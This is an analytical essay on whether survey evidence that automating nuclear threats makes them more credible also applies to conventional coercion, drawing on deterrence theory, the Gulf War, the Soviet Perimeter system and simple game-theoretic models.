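# Does automation that strengthens nuclear threats also strengthen conventional ones?

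## What would it mean for a finding about nuclear threats to carry over to conventional ones?

In the study of international politics, coercion means using threats or limited force to influence what another state does. Nuclear threats are terrifying but not always believable. Carrying one out against a country that can fire back invites nuclear retaliation, so the target may well conclude that the threat is a bluff. One remedy is to automate the threat, so that a machine would carry it out on detecting a set trigger, with no further human decision. In *Delegating Destruction*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) tested such a threat in survey experiments with British citizens and members of Parliament. They found that it could be more believable, or more likely to make respondents back down, than the same threat with a leader in charge.

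The two political scientists also noted that most military uses of automation will be outside the nuclear field. If automation makes nuclear threats more credible, they wrote, "it may suggest something about conventional deterrence and coercion as well". Conventional here means not involving nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. They left the question to future research, and their experiments don't test it.

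An earlier version of the study compares nuclear automation with past military technologies, which is a reason to take it seriously but not evidence that an effect on coercion carries over from one class of weapon to another. In *Out of the Loop*, a preprint from May 2025, Schwartz and Horowitz (2025) wrote that gunpowder, railroads, aircraft and precision-guided munitions changed the character of warfare, and that joining automation and AI to nuclear systems might do the same. They reasoned from conventional technologies to a nuclear one, while the question here is whether a nuclear finding applies to conventional weapons. The comparison also concerns how states fight, not what the four technologies did to coercion, and a new weapon can transform the battlefield while leaving threats about as persuasive as they were. The sentence is absent from the 2026 article, although a similar line about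 artillery, aircraft, submarines and smart bombs remains in its conclusion.

### The terms, in one conventional crisis

Iraq seized Kuwait in August 1990, and an American-led coalition drove it out early the next year. Biddle (2020), in *Coercion Theory*, uses the episode to show how different kinds of coercion can follow one another in a single conflict. The same example can illustrate all the terms needed here.

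Deterrence is persuading a target not to do something it has not yet done. In 1990, for example, the United States sent troops to the region to keep Iraq from advancing beyond Kuwait into Saudi Arabia. Compellence, a term the economist Thomas Schelling coined in 1966 in *The Art of Commitment*, is persuading a target to change what it is doing or to give something up, such as getting Iraq to leave Kuwait.

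Schelling distinguishes deterrence from compellence by timing and by who has to make the first move. A state that deters can take up its position and wait indefinitely, whereas a state that compels must act, or commit itself to acting. It must also set a deadline, as the UN Security Council did when it gave Iraq until 15 January 1991 to leave Kuwait, because otherwise the target can keep putting off compliance. Both kinds of threat also need an assurance, since a target that expects to suffer whatever it does has no reason to obey. Iraq had to believe that leaving Kuwait would end the attack.

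Compellence is generally thought to be harder than deterrence. Biddle cites the political scientist Alexander Downes, who reviewed five studies and concluded that compellence works only about 35 percent of the time. Successful deterrence is difficult to count. Iraq did not attack Saudi Arabia in the autumn of 1990, for example, but nobody can be certain that the American troops were the reason.

Threats can also be divided into punishment, which threatens to hurt the target, and denial, which threatens to stop it from getting what it wants by force. Threatening to bomb Iraq until its army left Kuwait was punishment, while threatening to wreck that army, so that Iraq could not hold Kuwait however much it was willing to suffer, was denial. The air campaign had elements of both. By Biddle's account, the strikes on Iraq served largely to compel a withdrawal, while those in Kuwait served mainly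 to wear down Iraqi forces there. The invasion that backed up these strikes was in the end what Schelling calls brute force rather than coercion, because an army that physically expels another does not need the other side to decide anything.

The comparison uses two separate measures, credibility and effectiveness. Credibility is how likely the target thinks it is that the threat will be carried out if defied. Effectiveness is how far the threat makes the target willing to back down. A highly credible threat can still fail. In the Gulf crisis, a threat of more bombing could hardly have been more credible once the bombing had begun, yet the Iraqi army still held Kuwait when the ground offensive opened in late February. A target may also give way to a threat it thinks improbable if the consequences are bad enough.

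The nuclear experiments tested a threat of punishment. In the scenario, Russia had invaded Estonia and threatened to launch at least one nuclear weapon at NATO targets if the alliance used missiles or strike aircraft against Russian troops there. Schwartz and Horowitz concede that whether this counts as deterrence or compellence depends on who is judging. The fact that NATO had not yet struck suggests deterrence, but holding back would have meant abandoning, at least in part, an existing promise to defend Estonia, which suggests compellence. They expected automation to add credibility in both cases and did not design the experiments to distinguish between them. Conventional threats are often threats of denial, about which the nuclear experiments provide no direct evidence.

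Schelling gives some grounds for caution about compellence. His standard devices for making a threat automatic are the trip-wire and the minefield, and both are deterrents, which the other side sets off by advancing. A trip-wire can even threaten damage far out of proportion to what it protects, since nothing explodes if the threat works. Holding up a large bomb and promising to throw it unless somebody moves is much less convincing, because the threat becomes believable only when the bomb is in the air, and by then it is too late to prevent the damage. Minefields also show that automated conventional threats are not new. Iraq laid mines along Kuwait's southern border, and they needed no order from Baghdad to go off. They could make an attacker hesitate, but they would have been of little use for getting an army out of a country it already occupied.

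### The decision and the danger

Automation can remove the human decision to fire from a threat, or it can remove the human who would be in danger when the firing starts. Everyday talk of drones and robots confuses the two, and military vocabulary only partly separates them. An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. An uninhabited weapon has no person aboard, whether a human or a machine decides when it fires. A weapon can be either without being the other, as four types of weapon already present in the Gulf in 1991 show.

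| | Crew in danger | No crew in danger |
|---|---|---|
| **A human decides to fire** | Piloted bomber | Cruise missile launched on order from far away |
| **A machine decides to fire** | Warship whose close-defence gun is in automatic mode | Minefield |

The nuclear experiments moved only from the upper row to the lower, changing who would decide to launch. In one version of the story Vladimir Putin would make the decision, and in the other a computer would make it on detecting a NATO missile launch or the deployment of strike aircraft. Russian crews faced the same danger in both versions. In any case, the main danger to people in a nuclear crisis is retaliation against whole populations, which handing the launch decision to a computer does not reduce.

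Conventional technology often changes both at once. A state that replaces piloted aircraft with drones that choose their own targets has moved diagonally across the table, and if its threats become more or less persuasive, the change in exposure may be the whole explanation. There is evidence that exposure matters, though it does not all point the same way. In July 1990, about a week before the invasion of Kuwait, Saddam Hussein told the American ambassador that hers was a society that "cannot accept 10,000 dead in one battle", according to the Iraqi transcript that The New York Times (1990) printed that September. A leader who reasons like that should take an American threat more seriously if no Americans would die in carrying it out. (He may also have been posturing. It was a diplomatic conversation, and the transcript came from his own government.)

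The opposite possibility is that threats are convincing because they put people in harm's way. RAND, an American research institute, ran a wargame for *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), an exploratory study of AI in conventional crises. Its researchers concluded that crewed systems may deter better than uninhabited ones, but also that allies and opponents may not see replacing crewed systems with uninhabited ones as a weaker commitment. To signal resolve, players also changed how much autonomy they gave their systems. The presence of people and the level of autonomy therefore played separate roles in the same game. This is thin evidence, because a player who switches a system to automatic shows only that they believe the move will impress the other side, not that it does.

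The word "decision" can also refer to different choices. A government might own thousands of autonomous weapons and still keep for itself the choice of whether to send them. Its threat would then not be automated in the sense of the nuclear experiments, because a leader could still decide not to carry it out. The machines would pick targets only after a human had decided to go to war, whereas the experiments automated the earlier and larger choice of whether to carry out the threat at all. Much of what armed forces now call autonomy leaves that choice to humans.

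### What an answer could look like

If the nuclear finding carried over in full, giving the decision to a machine would make a conventional threat more credible, or more effective, by roughly as much as it does a nuclear one. This would hold for deterrence and compellence, and for punishment and denial. An experiment could test this directly with four versions of the same crisis, in which the threat is either nuclear or conventional and either a leader or a computer controls it. Researchers would then compare how much the computer adds to the nuclear threat with how much it adds to the conventional one. In the preprint, Schwartz and Horowitz proposed that later studies include explicit conventional threats, which they had omitted for lack of space, but they described comparing nuclear and conventional threats in general. Unless the conventional threat was also automated, that comparison would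 show which weapon frightens people more, but would not show the effect of automation.

The finding could instead carry over under specific conditions, because a conventional crisis may share only some of the features that explain the nuclear effect. A computer does not take the ruinous consequences of a strike into account unless someone programs it to, so automation helps most where the target expects a human to back down. The target must also believe that the machine is switched on. In the experimental scenarios, British and American intelligence agencies confirmed that it was, but real opponents cannot count on such confirmation. Lonergan (2025) makes a similar argument in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*. She argues that military AI has no uniform effect on deterrence. In her account, autonomy may make threats more credible if a state can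 signal it to the adversary, but it can also undermine the assurance on which coercion depends, because the target may doubt that anyone could call off the machine after the target complied. She offers these as propositions for others to test.

Automation might instead affect conventional coercion by other routes, with the nuclear mechanism playing little part. That mechanism is tying hands, which means making it difficult or impossible for oneself to back out of a threat later. Machines can also keep soldiers out of danger or make the side that owns them more likely to win. A better chance of winning strengthens a threat of denial even if a leader makes every decision.

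Sawada, Boleslavsky and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Signals for Deterrence*, use a game-theoretic model to describe a less obvious route. Before a defender knows how much it will care about a future dispute, it commits to a rule that fixes which costly action it will take at each level of resolve. An automated system might apply the rule by issuing warnings that set off costly preparations, or by firing ammunition where it hurts nobody. Such a signal ordinarily has to be costly, or an irresolute state would copy it. A binding rule prevents copying, so the least costly visible action is enough. The defender has not committed to fight and can still back down when challenged. Sawada and colleagues cite the nuclear experiments as evidence that people see automated systems as a commitment device, but their model uses the device to commit a state to signalling rather than to fighting. The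 result comes from a model and rests on the demanding assumption that the algorithm assesses a government's resolve honestly and is known to do so.

More than one of these possibilities can hold at once, and they are hard to tell apart in real cases because a concession looks the same from the outside whichever of them caused it. Suppose a state deploys a large force of autonomous drones on a disputed border and its neighbour gives way. The neighbour may have feared that nobody could stop the drones once it crossed the line, which would be the nuclear effect in conventional form. It may also have judged that its opponent could now fight without losing soldiers, or that it would lose the battle.

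## What did the experiments on automated nuclear threats find?

Survey experiments can avoid this problem because researchers can change one feature of an imaginary crisis, keep everything else the same and compare the answers. Schwartz and Horowitz ran three in Britain between September 2023 and October 2024. In two samples of the public, automation made a Russian nuclear threat more believable. MPs did not find the threat more believable when a computer controlled it, but they were less willing to defy it.

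### The scenario

The crisis is set in 2030. The war in Ukraine ended five years earlier with Russia holding much of eastern Ukraine, Vladimir Putin is still in power, and Russian troops have just invaded Estonia. Putin threatens to launch "at least one" nuclear weapon at military or civilian targets in Britain and elsewhere in Europe if NATO uses missiles or strike aircraft against the troops. Schwartz and Horowitz chose "at least one" because respondents might have dismissed a threat to start with a massive barrage, given that NATO could reply in kind.

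In the first study, half of the respondents then read that Putin would make the final decision, and half that a computer "rather than Putin" would. In both versions, intelligence agencies confirmed Putin's order, and in the automated version they also confirmed that the system was on. Schwartz and Horowitz wanted to compare the two threats at full strength, so they removed any doubt about whether the system was real. Their results therefore apply to a target that already believes the threat is automated.

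The automated version changes who decides, but it also includes an extra public announcement by Putin and mentions artificial intelligence to respondents. A public announcement can itself make a threat more credible, because a leader who goes back on it risks punishment at home. Part of the measured effect may therefore come from the announcement.

Schwartz and Horowitz measured credibility by asking respondents for the percentage chance that Russia would use at least one nuclear weapon if NATO crossed Putin's red line. They measured effectiveness by asking how strongly respondents would support or oppose Britain crossing it alongside its allies, on a seven-point scale. They also asked how likely Russia was to use a nuclear weapon by mistake even if NATO did not cross the line.

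### Perimeter, the Soviet precedent

Perimeter, also known as Dead Hand, is a partial precedent for handing a nuclear launch to a machine. The Soviet Union devised it in the 1970s to retaliate even if a surprise attack killed the country's leaders. Blair (1993) reconstructed how it worked in *Russia's Doomsday Weapons*, using interviews with Russians who had designed and operated it and with American officials who corroborated key details.

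In a crisis the general staff would switch the system on by sending a radio bunker south of Moscow a message containing part of the codes that unlocked the missiles. If instruments at the bunker then detected both a break in communications with the general staff and nuclear explosions nearby, the equipment would assemble a launch order and transmit it through a buried antenna to rockets as far as 600 miles away. These rockets, which carried radio transmitters, would launch automatically and fly over the missile fields for half an hour, broadcasting the order to fire. The missiles would then launch without any action by their crews. On 13 November 1984 American intelligence tracked a test of the whole launch sequence, in which a rocket from the Kapustin Yar test site relayed the order to a missile in Kazakhstan, which then flew to a test range on the Kamchatka peninsula.

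Accounts differ on how much control Perimeter left to the people in the bunker. According to Blair, a small team was needed only to carry out "certain mechanical procedures". The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, summarising a 2009 Wired article by Nicholas Thompson, describes a single man in a hidden bunker with a launch button. Schwartz and Horowitz likewise write that Perimeter would pass launch authority to a lower-level official, and they call it semi-autonomous. The disagreement matters because a man with a launch button can decline to press it. RAND's description of Perimeter as allowing a launch without oversight or real-time commands from national leaders fits both accounts.

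Humans had to activate Perimeter in either case, and it served a different purpose from the computer in the Estonian scenario. Perimeter was meant to make retaliation possible after a nuclear attack on Soviet territory, when willingness to retaliate was hardly in doubt. The computer in the experiments would start a nuclear war in response to conventional strikes on an invading army, a step that a human leader might well refuse to take. The Soviet Union also kept Perimeter secret, which makes little sense if its purpose was to frighten an opponent. Perimeter is good evidence that a government will automate most of a launch sequence, but no evidence that doing so wins concessions. Schwartz and Horowitz turned to experiments partly because they had no historical data on automated systems in nuclear coercion.

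Russia seems to have kept the system. Blair reported in 1993 that it was still on combat alert, and the blog Russian Defense Policy later translated an Interfax news agency report that Russia had modernised it (*"Dead Hand" Alive and Modernized?*).

### What automation changed

The table gives the effect of putting a computer in charge instead of Putin, when the nuclear threat is explicit in both cases.

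| | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Sample** | 800 UK adults, September 2023 | About 1,060 UK adults, February 2024 | 117 MPs, October 2024 |
| **Explicit threats each person read** | One | One | Both, in random order |
| **Perceived chance of nuclear use** | Up 12.3 points | Up, statistically significant | About 39% either way |
| **Crossing the red line** | Strong opposition 20%, against 10.9% | Less support, but not significant | Support about 9 points lower |
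| **Perceived risk of an accident** | Up more than 13 points | Up, statistically significant | No significant change |

Study 1 supports both main predictions, though more firmly for credibility than for effectiveness. Strong opposition to crossing the red line nearly doubled, but between 42 and 47 percent of respondents still wanted to cross it. Schwartz and Horowitz attribute this partly to Britain's promise to defend Estonia and partly to a belief among some respondents that Russia was bluffing. In the preprint, they also estimate that credibility accounted for a little over a quarter of the effect on willingness to back down. Such estimates rest on strong assumptions, but this one suggests that people had reasons to give way to the computer besides thinking it more likely to fire.

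Schwartz and Horowitz also expected the automated threat to backfire on Russia by making the British public feel more threatened, more supportive of military spending and less willing to give up nuclear weapons. It did not do any of these things significantly. They suggest that an explicit nuclear threat, automated or not, already pushes such attitudes close to their limits.

Study 2 removed the sentence saying that a computer "rather than Putin" makes the final decision, along with the matching sentence about Putin in the other version. The softer wording is more realistic, since a real system might well let a human override it, but it also blurs the contrast between the two threats. The effect on credibility remained. The effect on willingness to back down was still in the expected direction, but it was too imprecise to distinguish from chance.

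In *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, an essay for the website War on the Rocks, Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) report that credibility rose by over 13 points among the public, in a sample of over 1,000 people. They do not name the survey, but the sample size matches Study 2. They call the changes "meaningful but modest" and stress that large shares of MPs and the public did not change their views at all.

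Automation raised the public's estimates of nuclear use but left the MPs' unchanged. The softer wording cannot explain this, because the MPs read it too. A lack of statistical precision is not a convincing explanation either. The experiment detected a difference of less than 4 points among the same 117 MPs when the threat changed in another way, and an effect as large as the public's would almost certainly have shown up.

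### Naming nuclear weapons and handing over control

That other change was from an ambiguous threat to an explicit one. The preprint reports on the ambiguous version, which the published article leaves to its appendix. In this version, Putin warns NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft and adds that Russia's early-warning systems could detect them, but he does not mention nuclear weapons. The MPs and all 800 people in Study 1 read this version first, answered the questions, and then read the same crisis again with an explicit nuclear threat.

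Making the threat explicit changed the public's answers considerably. The share who thought Russia would probably use a nuclear weapon if NATO crossed the line rose from 35 percent after the ambiguous warning to 56 percent after an explicit threat, and support for crossing the line fell from 54 to 45 percent. Schwartz and Horowitz report the following average answers from the MPs.

| MPs' average answers | Ambiguous threat | Explicit, Putin decides | Explicit, computer decides |
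|---|---|---|---|
| **Perceived chance of nuclear use** | 34.3% | 38.5% | 39.1% |
| **Effectiveness, on a seven-point scale** | 2.5 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| **Perceived risk of an accident** | – | 26.3% | 28.2% |

Almost all of the rise in credibility among MPs came from naming nuclear weapons. Schwartz and Horowitz put that step at 3.6 points and the further step to automation at 0.6, which is indistinguishable from zero. (The first figure is slightly smaller than the averages imply, probably because some MPs skipped a question.)

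Automation's measured effect on how well the threat works depends on how responses are counted. On the full seven-point scale, making the threat explicit moved MPs by an average of 0.39 points, and automating it moved them by a further 0.18, about half as much. Schwartz and Horowitz also counted the MPs who would support crossing the line. That share was 13.3 percentage points lower under the automated threat than under the ambiguous one. About 9 of those points came from putting a computer rather than Putin in control, and only about 4 from explicitness. The two measures differ because the count changes only when an MP stops being a supporter, whereas the average reflects every shift in strength of feeling. Both estimates of automation's effect are statistically significant, but the much-quoted 9-point drop makes the effect look larger than the 0.18-point shift does.

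The evidence on automation is cleaner in one respect than the evidence on explicitness. Schwartz and Horowitz randomised which explicit threat people read or, for MPs, the order of the explicit threats, but the ambiguous warning always came first. Only the explicit threats came with confirmation from intelligence agencies, so some of the apparent effect of explicitness may come from hearing that Putin had actually given an order.

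### Why MPs backed down without believing the threat more

One of Schwartz and Horowitz's two explanations for the MPs' answers is uncertainty. An MP might give the same best guess for both threats but feel less sure of it when a computer is in charge, because the technology is new and nobody can reason or bargain with it. They compare this to Pascal's wager, the argument that it is prudent to believe in God, even though God may not exist, because wrongly disbelieving would bring an infinite loss. Similarly, the harm from nuclear war might have no limit, while the harm from backing down over Estonia is finite.

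This account is incomplete. Uncertainty about the chance of disaster shouldn't matter to an MP who cares only about that chance, because a firm 39 percent and an even split between 9 and 69 percent give the same expected harm. Pascal's wager applies equally to both threats, since a 39 percent chance of nuclear use is appalling whether a person or a computer decides. For the account to work, the MPs must either have disliked uncertainty for its own sake or have been unsure about something the survey did not measure, such as whether a computer that had launched one weapon would stop there. If they were worried about how bad things could get, a conventional threat should cause less of that worry, because its worst case is usually much less severe.

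Their other explanation is that MPs who abandon an ally have to justify themselves to voters, and an unprecedented automated launch system is a better excuse than the kind of nuclear threat everyone could have foreseen. This effect would not depend on nuclear weapons, so it could carry over to conventional ones, but it would presumably fade as automated weapons became familiar. The explanation is also incomplete, because members of the public, who have no voters to answer to, were also more willing to back down in Study 1.

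Neither explanation has direct support, since the survey did not measure how confident MPs were in their estimates or how they expected voters to react. Fear of an accident does not explain the finding, because automation raised the MPs' estimate of that risk by less than 2 points, which was not significant. The finding may also be partly due to chance. It comes from 117 people, the effect is modest on the full scale, and automation had no significant effect on willingness to back down in the larger public sample that read the same wording.

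### What the evidence can support

All of these answers are hypothetical. Respondents risked nothing by defying Russia, and the MPs were answering an online survey, not deciding within hours as a prime minister might have to. In November 2024, a few weeks after the MPs' survey, the British prime minister Keir Starmer said that irresponsible Russian nuclear rhetoric was "not going to deter our support for Ukraine". Schwartz and Horowitz think their results cast doubt on that. But Starmer was speaking about Ukraine, not a NATO ally under invasion, and a government under threat has every reason to sound firmer than its members feel. Random assignment makes the difference between responses to the two threats more trustworthy than the level of response to either one. It cannot show that the difference would hold in a real crisis, where governments have many other signs of an opponent's resolve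 to consider.

Schwartz and Horowitz defend their use of public samples partly by arguing that leaders respond to public opinion. They also cite a review by the political scientist Joshua Kertzer of 162 pairs of experiments, each conducted on both an elite and a public sample. By their summary, more than 98 percent of the effects did not differ in direction between the two groups, and almost 90 percent did not differ in size. Guntermann and Lenz (2022), in *Replication of "Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior" by Joshua Kertzer*, give the exact count as 19 statistically significant differences out of 162. However, a real difference may fail to reach statistical significance, especially when the elite sample is small.

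Kertzer's average is of limited help here because elites and the public diverged on this question. Automation raised the public's estimate of the likelihood of nuclear use by 12 points and the MPs' by less than 1. The comparison is rough because the studies differ in design, but MPs are closer than the public to the people who would have to decide. The MPs' result on credibility therefore deserves more weight in predicting how governments would react to an automated threat.

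Schwartz and Horowitz acknowledge that the scenario also mixes deterrence with compellence. If automation helps much more with one than with the other, the surveys would show only the combined effect.

The largest gap for comparing weapons is that no participant in any of the three studies read a conventional threat. NATO's conventional missiles and aircraft trigger the computer, but the punishment is always nuclear. Surveys about conventional military AI exist, but they measure approval. Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026) asked 9,000 people in nine countries, including China, Germany and the United States, whether they supported military AI. The cross-national experiment *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?* also measures approval. Someone can strongly disapprove of an autonomous weapon and still be quite sure that an enemy would use it.

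### The missing experiment

The four-version test of nuclear and conventional threats could use the same Estonian crisis. Its conventional versions might threaten missile strikes on the same targets in Britain and Europe, with the same red line and the same confirmation from intelligence agencies. The finding would carry over to conventional threats if the computer had about the same effect on both kinds of threat, but not if it had an effect only on nuclear ones.

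Such an experiment needs far more people than Study 1. Suppose that the computer adds 12 points to the credibility of the nuclear threat and half as much to that of the conventional one. Researchers would then be looking for a gap of 6 points between two effects, each of which is already a difference between two averages, and the sampling errors of all four averages accumulate. If each person reads only one version, the number needed in each group is

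n = 4 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 30² ÷ 6² ≈ 784

The 4 reflects the four groups. The 1.96 comes from the usual 5 percent threshold for statistical significance, and the 0.84 from requiring an 80 percent chance of detecting a true 6-point gap. The 30 is an assumed standard deviation, a measure of how widely people's answers spread on the scale from 0 to 100. Four groups of 784 make about 3,100 people, nearly four times as many as in Study 1. If the standard deviation were 25 points, about 540 people per group would be enough, and if it were 35, nearly 1,070 would be needed.

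A survey of 800 people, with 200 assigned to each of the four versions, would be too small. It could reliably detect only gaps of about 12 points or more, so researchers would notice if the effect vanished for conventional weapons but would probably miss it if the effect halved. With 784 people in each group, the margin of error is about 4 points either way, so a measured gap of zero would be fairly good evidence that the effect carries over almost in full. The same result from a small survey would be very weak evidence. Separating deterrence from compellence in the same experiment would require eight versions, and about 12,500 people would be needed to find out whether the 6-point gap differs by 6 points between the two kinds of threat.

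The House of Commons has only 650 members, so a study of MPs would have to show each of them several versions, as Study 3 did. Schwartz and Horowitz cite research in which this approach reduced standard errors by between 20 and 58 percent. Reductions of that size would lower the total number of people needed for the four-version test to roughly 2,000 at most and 550 at least, and 550 is still most of the House.

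Even with a large enough sample, the results would be hard to interpret. If respondents think there is an 85 percent chance that Putin would carry out a conventional strike himself, automation can raise that estimate by at most 15 points, and in practice by fewer, because some people will already have answered 100. A smaller effect might then reflect the top of the scale and be weak evidence of how people think about machines. Researchers could guard against this by piloting several conventional threats and choosing one that people find about as doubtful as the nuclear threat when Putin is in control.

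## Does a machine's commitment add anything when the threatened attack is conventional?

Nobody has run that experiment yet, but the theory behind automated threats gives some idea of what it would find. Suppose a state threatens to attack its neighbour unless the neighbour hands over a disputed province, and the neighbour refuses. The threat has now failed, and a sensible leader will back down if attacking would do the state more harm than good. The neighbour can predict this, so it refuses. The leader would do better to have no choice. If an attack were certain to follow a refusal, the neighbour would have to weigh losing the province against fighting a war, and it might give way without a fight.

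The political scientist Dan Reiter (2025) recounts in the *Introduction* to his book Untied Hands that Schelling took this idea from the economics of bargaining. In 1954 the Eisenhower administration announced a policy of "massive retaliation", which threatened general nuclear war over even minor aggression against American allies. If an ally were attacked, the United States would have to choose between suicide and surrender, and an enemy could guess that it would choose surrender. Schelling responded in a 1956 article that a state should leave itself almost no freedom to decide later whether to carry out its threat.

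### The game of chicken

In the game of chicken, two drivers race towards each other, and the first to swerve loses. Strategists use it as a simple model of a nuclear crisis. In the illustrative payoffs below, driver A's result comes first in each pair.

| | B swerves | B keeps going |
|---|---|---|
| **A swerves** | 0, 0 | −1, +1 |
| **A keeps going** | +1, −1 | −10, −10 |

Each driver wants to keep going if the other swerves, and to swerve if the other keeps going. The game therefore has two stable outcomes, each with a different loser, and the payoffs alone do not determine which will happen. A can determine the outcome by pulling off the steering wheel and throwing it out of the window. B then loses 1 point by swerving or 10 by keeping going, so B swerves. This works only if B sees it and A cannot undo it, as Collins sets out in *Strategic moves and commitment*. If both drivers throw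 out their wheels at once, they crash.

Commentators have long applied this logic to conventional threats too. *Chicken Is a Madman's Game* (1991), a Los Angeles Times opinion article published shortly before the deadline for Iraq to leave Kuwait, recalled Schelling's question about which of two dynamite trucks backs up when they meet on a road wide enough for one. It answered that the amount of dynamite is irrelevant and that the driver who can show he is unable to stop wins. According to the article, President Bush wanted Saddam Hussein to believe that the United States was similarly unable to stop.

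But the amount of dynamite does matter. With the payoffs above, B should swerve if there is more than a 10 percent chance that A will keep going. If each driver lost only 2 points in a crash, B should swerve only if that chance was above 50 percent. If each lost half a point, less than they would lose from the humiliation of swerving, B would keep going even when certain that A would too. A would also keep going without throwing away the wheel, so throwing it away would change nothing. Conventional conflicts cover this range, from border skirmishes, which both sides may prefer to backing down, to wars that either side would do almost anything to avoid.

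### Tying hands and sinking costs

Throwing away the wheel is an extreme way of tying one's hands. In *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (1997), the political scientist James Fearon contrasts tying hands with sinking costs. Leaders tie their hands by creating a penalty they will suffer only if they fail to follow through, such as voters' anger over a broken public promise. They sink costs by spending money in advance, for example on mobilising troops, and that money is gone whether or not a war follows.

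Suppose a leader has an even chance of winning a war over something worth 12 points, and would lose 10 points by fighting, whatever the outcome. Fighting is worth 6 − 10 = −4 on average and backing down is worth 0, so the leader backs down. A public promise that makes the leader lose 5 points for backing down reverses the choice, because −4 is better than −5. Spending 5 points on mobilisation in advance does not, because the leader is 5 points worse off either way. Sunk costs can still persuade, but only as evidence, since a leader who did not care much about the issue would be unlikely to incur them.

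In Fearon's model, leaders never bluff with either kind of signal, and they do better on average by tying hands, even though this creates a greater risk of war. Fearon admits that the result about bluffing is hard to reconcile with some real cases. Slantchev (2005), in *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises*, gives one reason the two kinds of signal are hard to separate in practice. Mobilising costs money, but it also raises the chance of winning, which makes a leader more willing to fight. In the example, raising that chance from 50 to 90 percent would make fighting worth 10.8 − 10 = 0.8 points, and the leader would no longer want to back down. Slantchev finds that bluffing becomes possible again in a model that includes this effect.

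Autonomous weapons can work in any of these ways. Buying them sinks costs and may improve the chances of winning, but a government ties its hands only if it also lets a machine decide whether to attack. Reiter lists this among five tools for tying hands, alongside brinkmanship, alliance promises, tripwire forces and leaders who are mad or pretend to be. He explains its appeal in a line that Schwartz and Horowitz quote: "a computer is untroubled if an action is genocidal or suicidal". Few conventional attacks are genocidal or suicidal, and if a leader would order the attack anyway, it makes no difference that a computer would be untroubled by it.

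### How much difference could a machine make?

A simple model makes it possible to compare the gains. Let p be the chance, in the target's eyes, that the coercer will carry out the threat. Let D be the harm the target would then suffer, and V the value to the target of whatever it is being asked to give up or leave alone. If the target defies the threat, it can expect to gain V and to lose p × D. It therefore yields if

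p × D > V

Automation that raises p by Δp raises the left-hand side by D × Δp. This changes the outcome only if the target's stake lies between p × D and (p + Δp) × D, a band of width D × Δp. A target with a smaller stake would have yielded anyway, and one with a larger stake still refuses.

The three cases below are illustrative. The nuclear case uses the rise of about 12 points that Schwartz and Horowitz found in their first public sample, and the other numbers are assumptions. The conventional threat that a leader would have good reason to avoid carrying out might be a strike on the forces of a nuclear power.

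| | Harm (D) | p with a leader | p with a machine | Target yields if stake is below | Width of band |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Nuclear** | 100 | 0.40 | 0.52 | 40, rising to 52 | 12 |
| **Ordinary conventional** | 20 | 0.85 | 1.00 | 17, rising to 20 | 3 |
| **Conventional but costly to carry out** | 20 | 0.30 | 0.80 | 6, rising to 16 | 10 |

The machine adds slightly more credibility to the ordinary conventional threat than to the nuclear one, 15 points against 12, but the conventional threat's band is only a quarter as wide because the harm is smaller. Even a perfect machine cannot do better, since p cannot exceed 1. A conventional threat with a harm of 20 would need a Δp of 0.60 to gain as much as the nuclear threat does. This is possible only if the target thinks the leader would act with a probability of at most 40 percent.

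The number of disputes automation would settle depends on how often stakes fall within the band, as well as on the band's width. States quarrel over fishing grounds and border posts more often than over their survival, so a band from 6 to 16 might contain more real disputes than a band from 40 to 52. The nuclear row may also overstate automation's effect. If automation raises credibility by less than a point, as it did among British MPs, the nuclear band is less than 1 wide. The MPs' greater willingness to back down would then need some other explanation, because in the model automation works only through p.

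The ordinary conventional case also assumes a machine that never fails. If the target thought that machine had an 80 percent chance of firing, as in the costly case, automation would lower p from 0.85 to 0.80, and the target would yield only over stakes below 16 instead of 17. (p would not fall if the leader could still order the attack after the machine failed to fire.) Automation raises credibility only if the target thinks the machine is more likely to attack than the leader is, so it is most useful when the leader would be reluctant, whatever the weapon.

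These calculations describe punishment, after which the target still has whatever it refused to give up. A successful threat of denial takes the prize away as well. Suppose that the threat is to defend a piece of territory, and that the defence has an even chance of succeeding if the defender fights. The attacker then expects V × (1 − p/2) − p × D from defying the threat, and holds back if

V < p × D ÷ (1 − p/2)

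With the same values for p and D, a machine would raise the threshold from about 30 to 40 for the ordinary conventional threat and from about 7 to 27 for the costly one. The machine still helps the reluctant coercer more, but it now adds nearly as much to the ordinary threat as to the nuclear threat of punishment.

### An ally, a small incursion and a weak opponent

Defending an ally is a good candidate for automation, because outsiders may doubt that a state will fight for another. Schelling pointed out that when Churchill said the British would fight on the beaches, nobody supposed he had recalculated whether that was the right policy. Declaring war on Germany for attacking Poland, by contrast, was a matter of policy, which a government can change. If a machine raised the perceived chance of a conventional defence from 40 to 80 percent, with a harm of 20, the band would be 8 wide for punishment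 and wider for denial. A machine that protected the state's own territory would add little, since an attacker already expects resistance there.

Governments have generally chosen not to bind themselves so tightly to their allies. Reiter argues that every alliance treaty since 1945 is worded flexibly enough that members can stay out of a war without breaking it. He also disputes the common view that Truman, Eisenhower or Kennedy sent small contingents to Europe as a tripwire, so that the soldiers' deaths would force the United States to fight. In his view, leaders fear being dragged into the wrong war more than they value credibility, so they prefer to sink costs, which leaves them free to back out. In a later chapter, *Leaders without Reason and Machines without Souls* (2025), Reiter writes that no state has given a computer the ability to carry out a commitment to go to war, even with the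 Soviet Perimeter system.

If Reiter is right, states will be least willing to automate the threats that automation would strengthen most. When carrying out a threat would do a state great harm, others doubt that its leader would go through with it, and handing the threat to a machine is dangerous for the same reason. A government might be willing to automate its response to a weak raiding party, but it would have responded anyway, so automation would add little.

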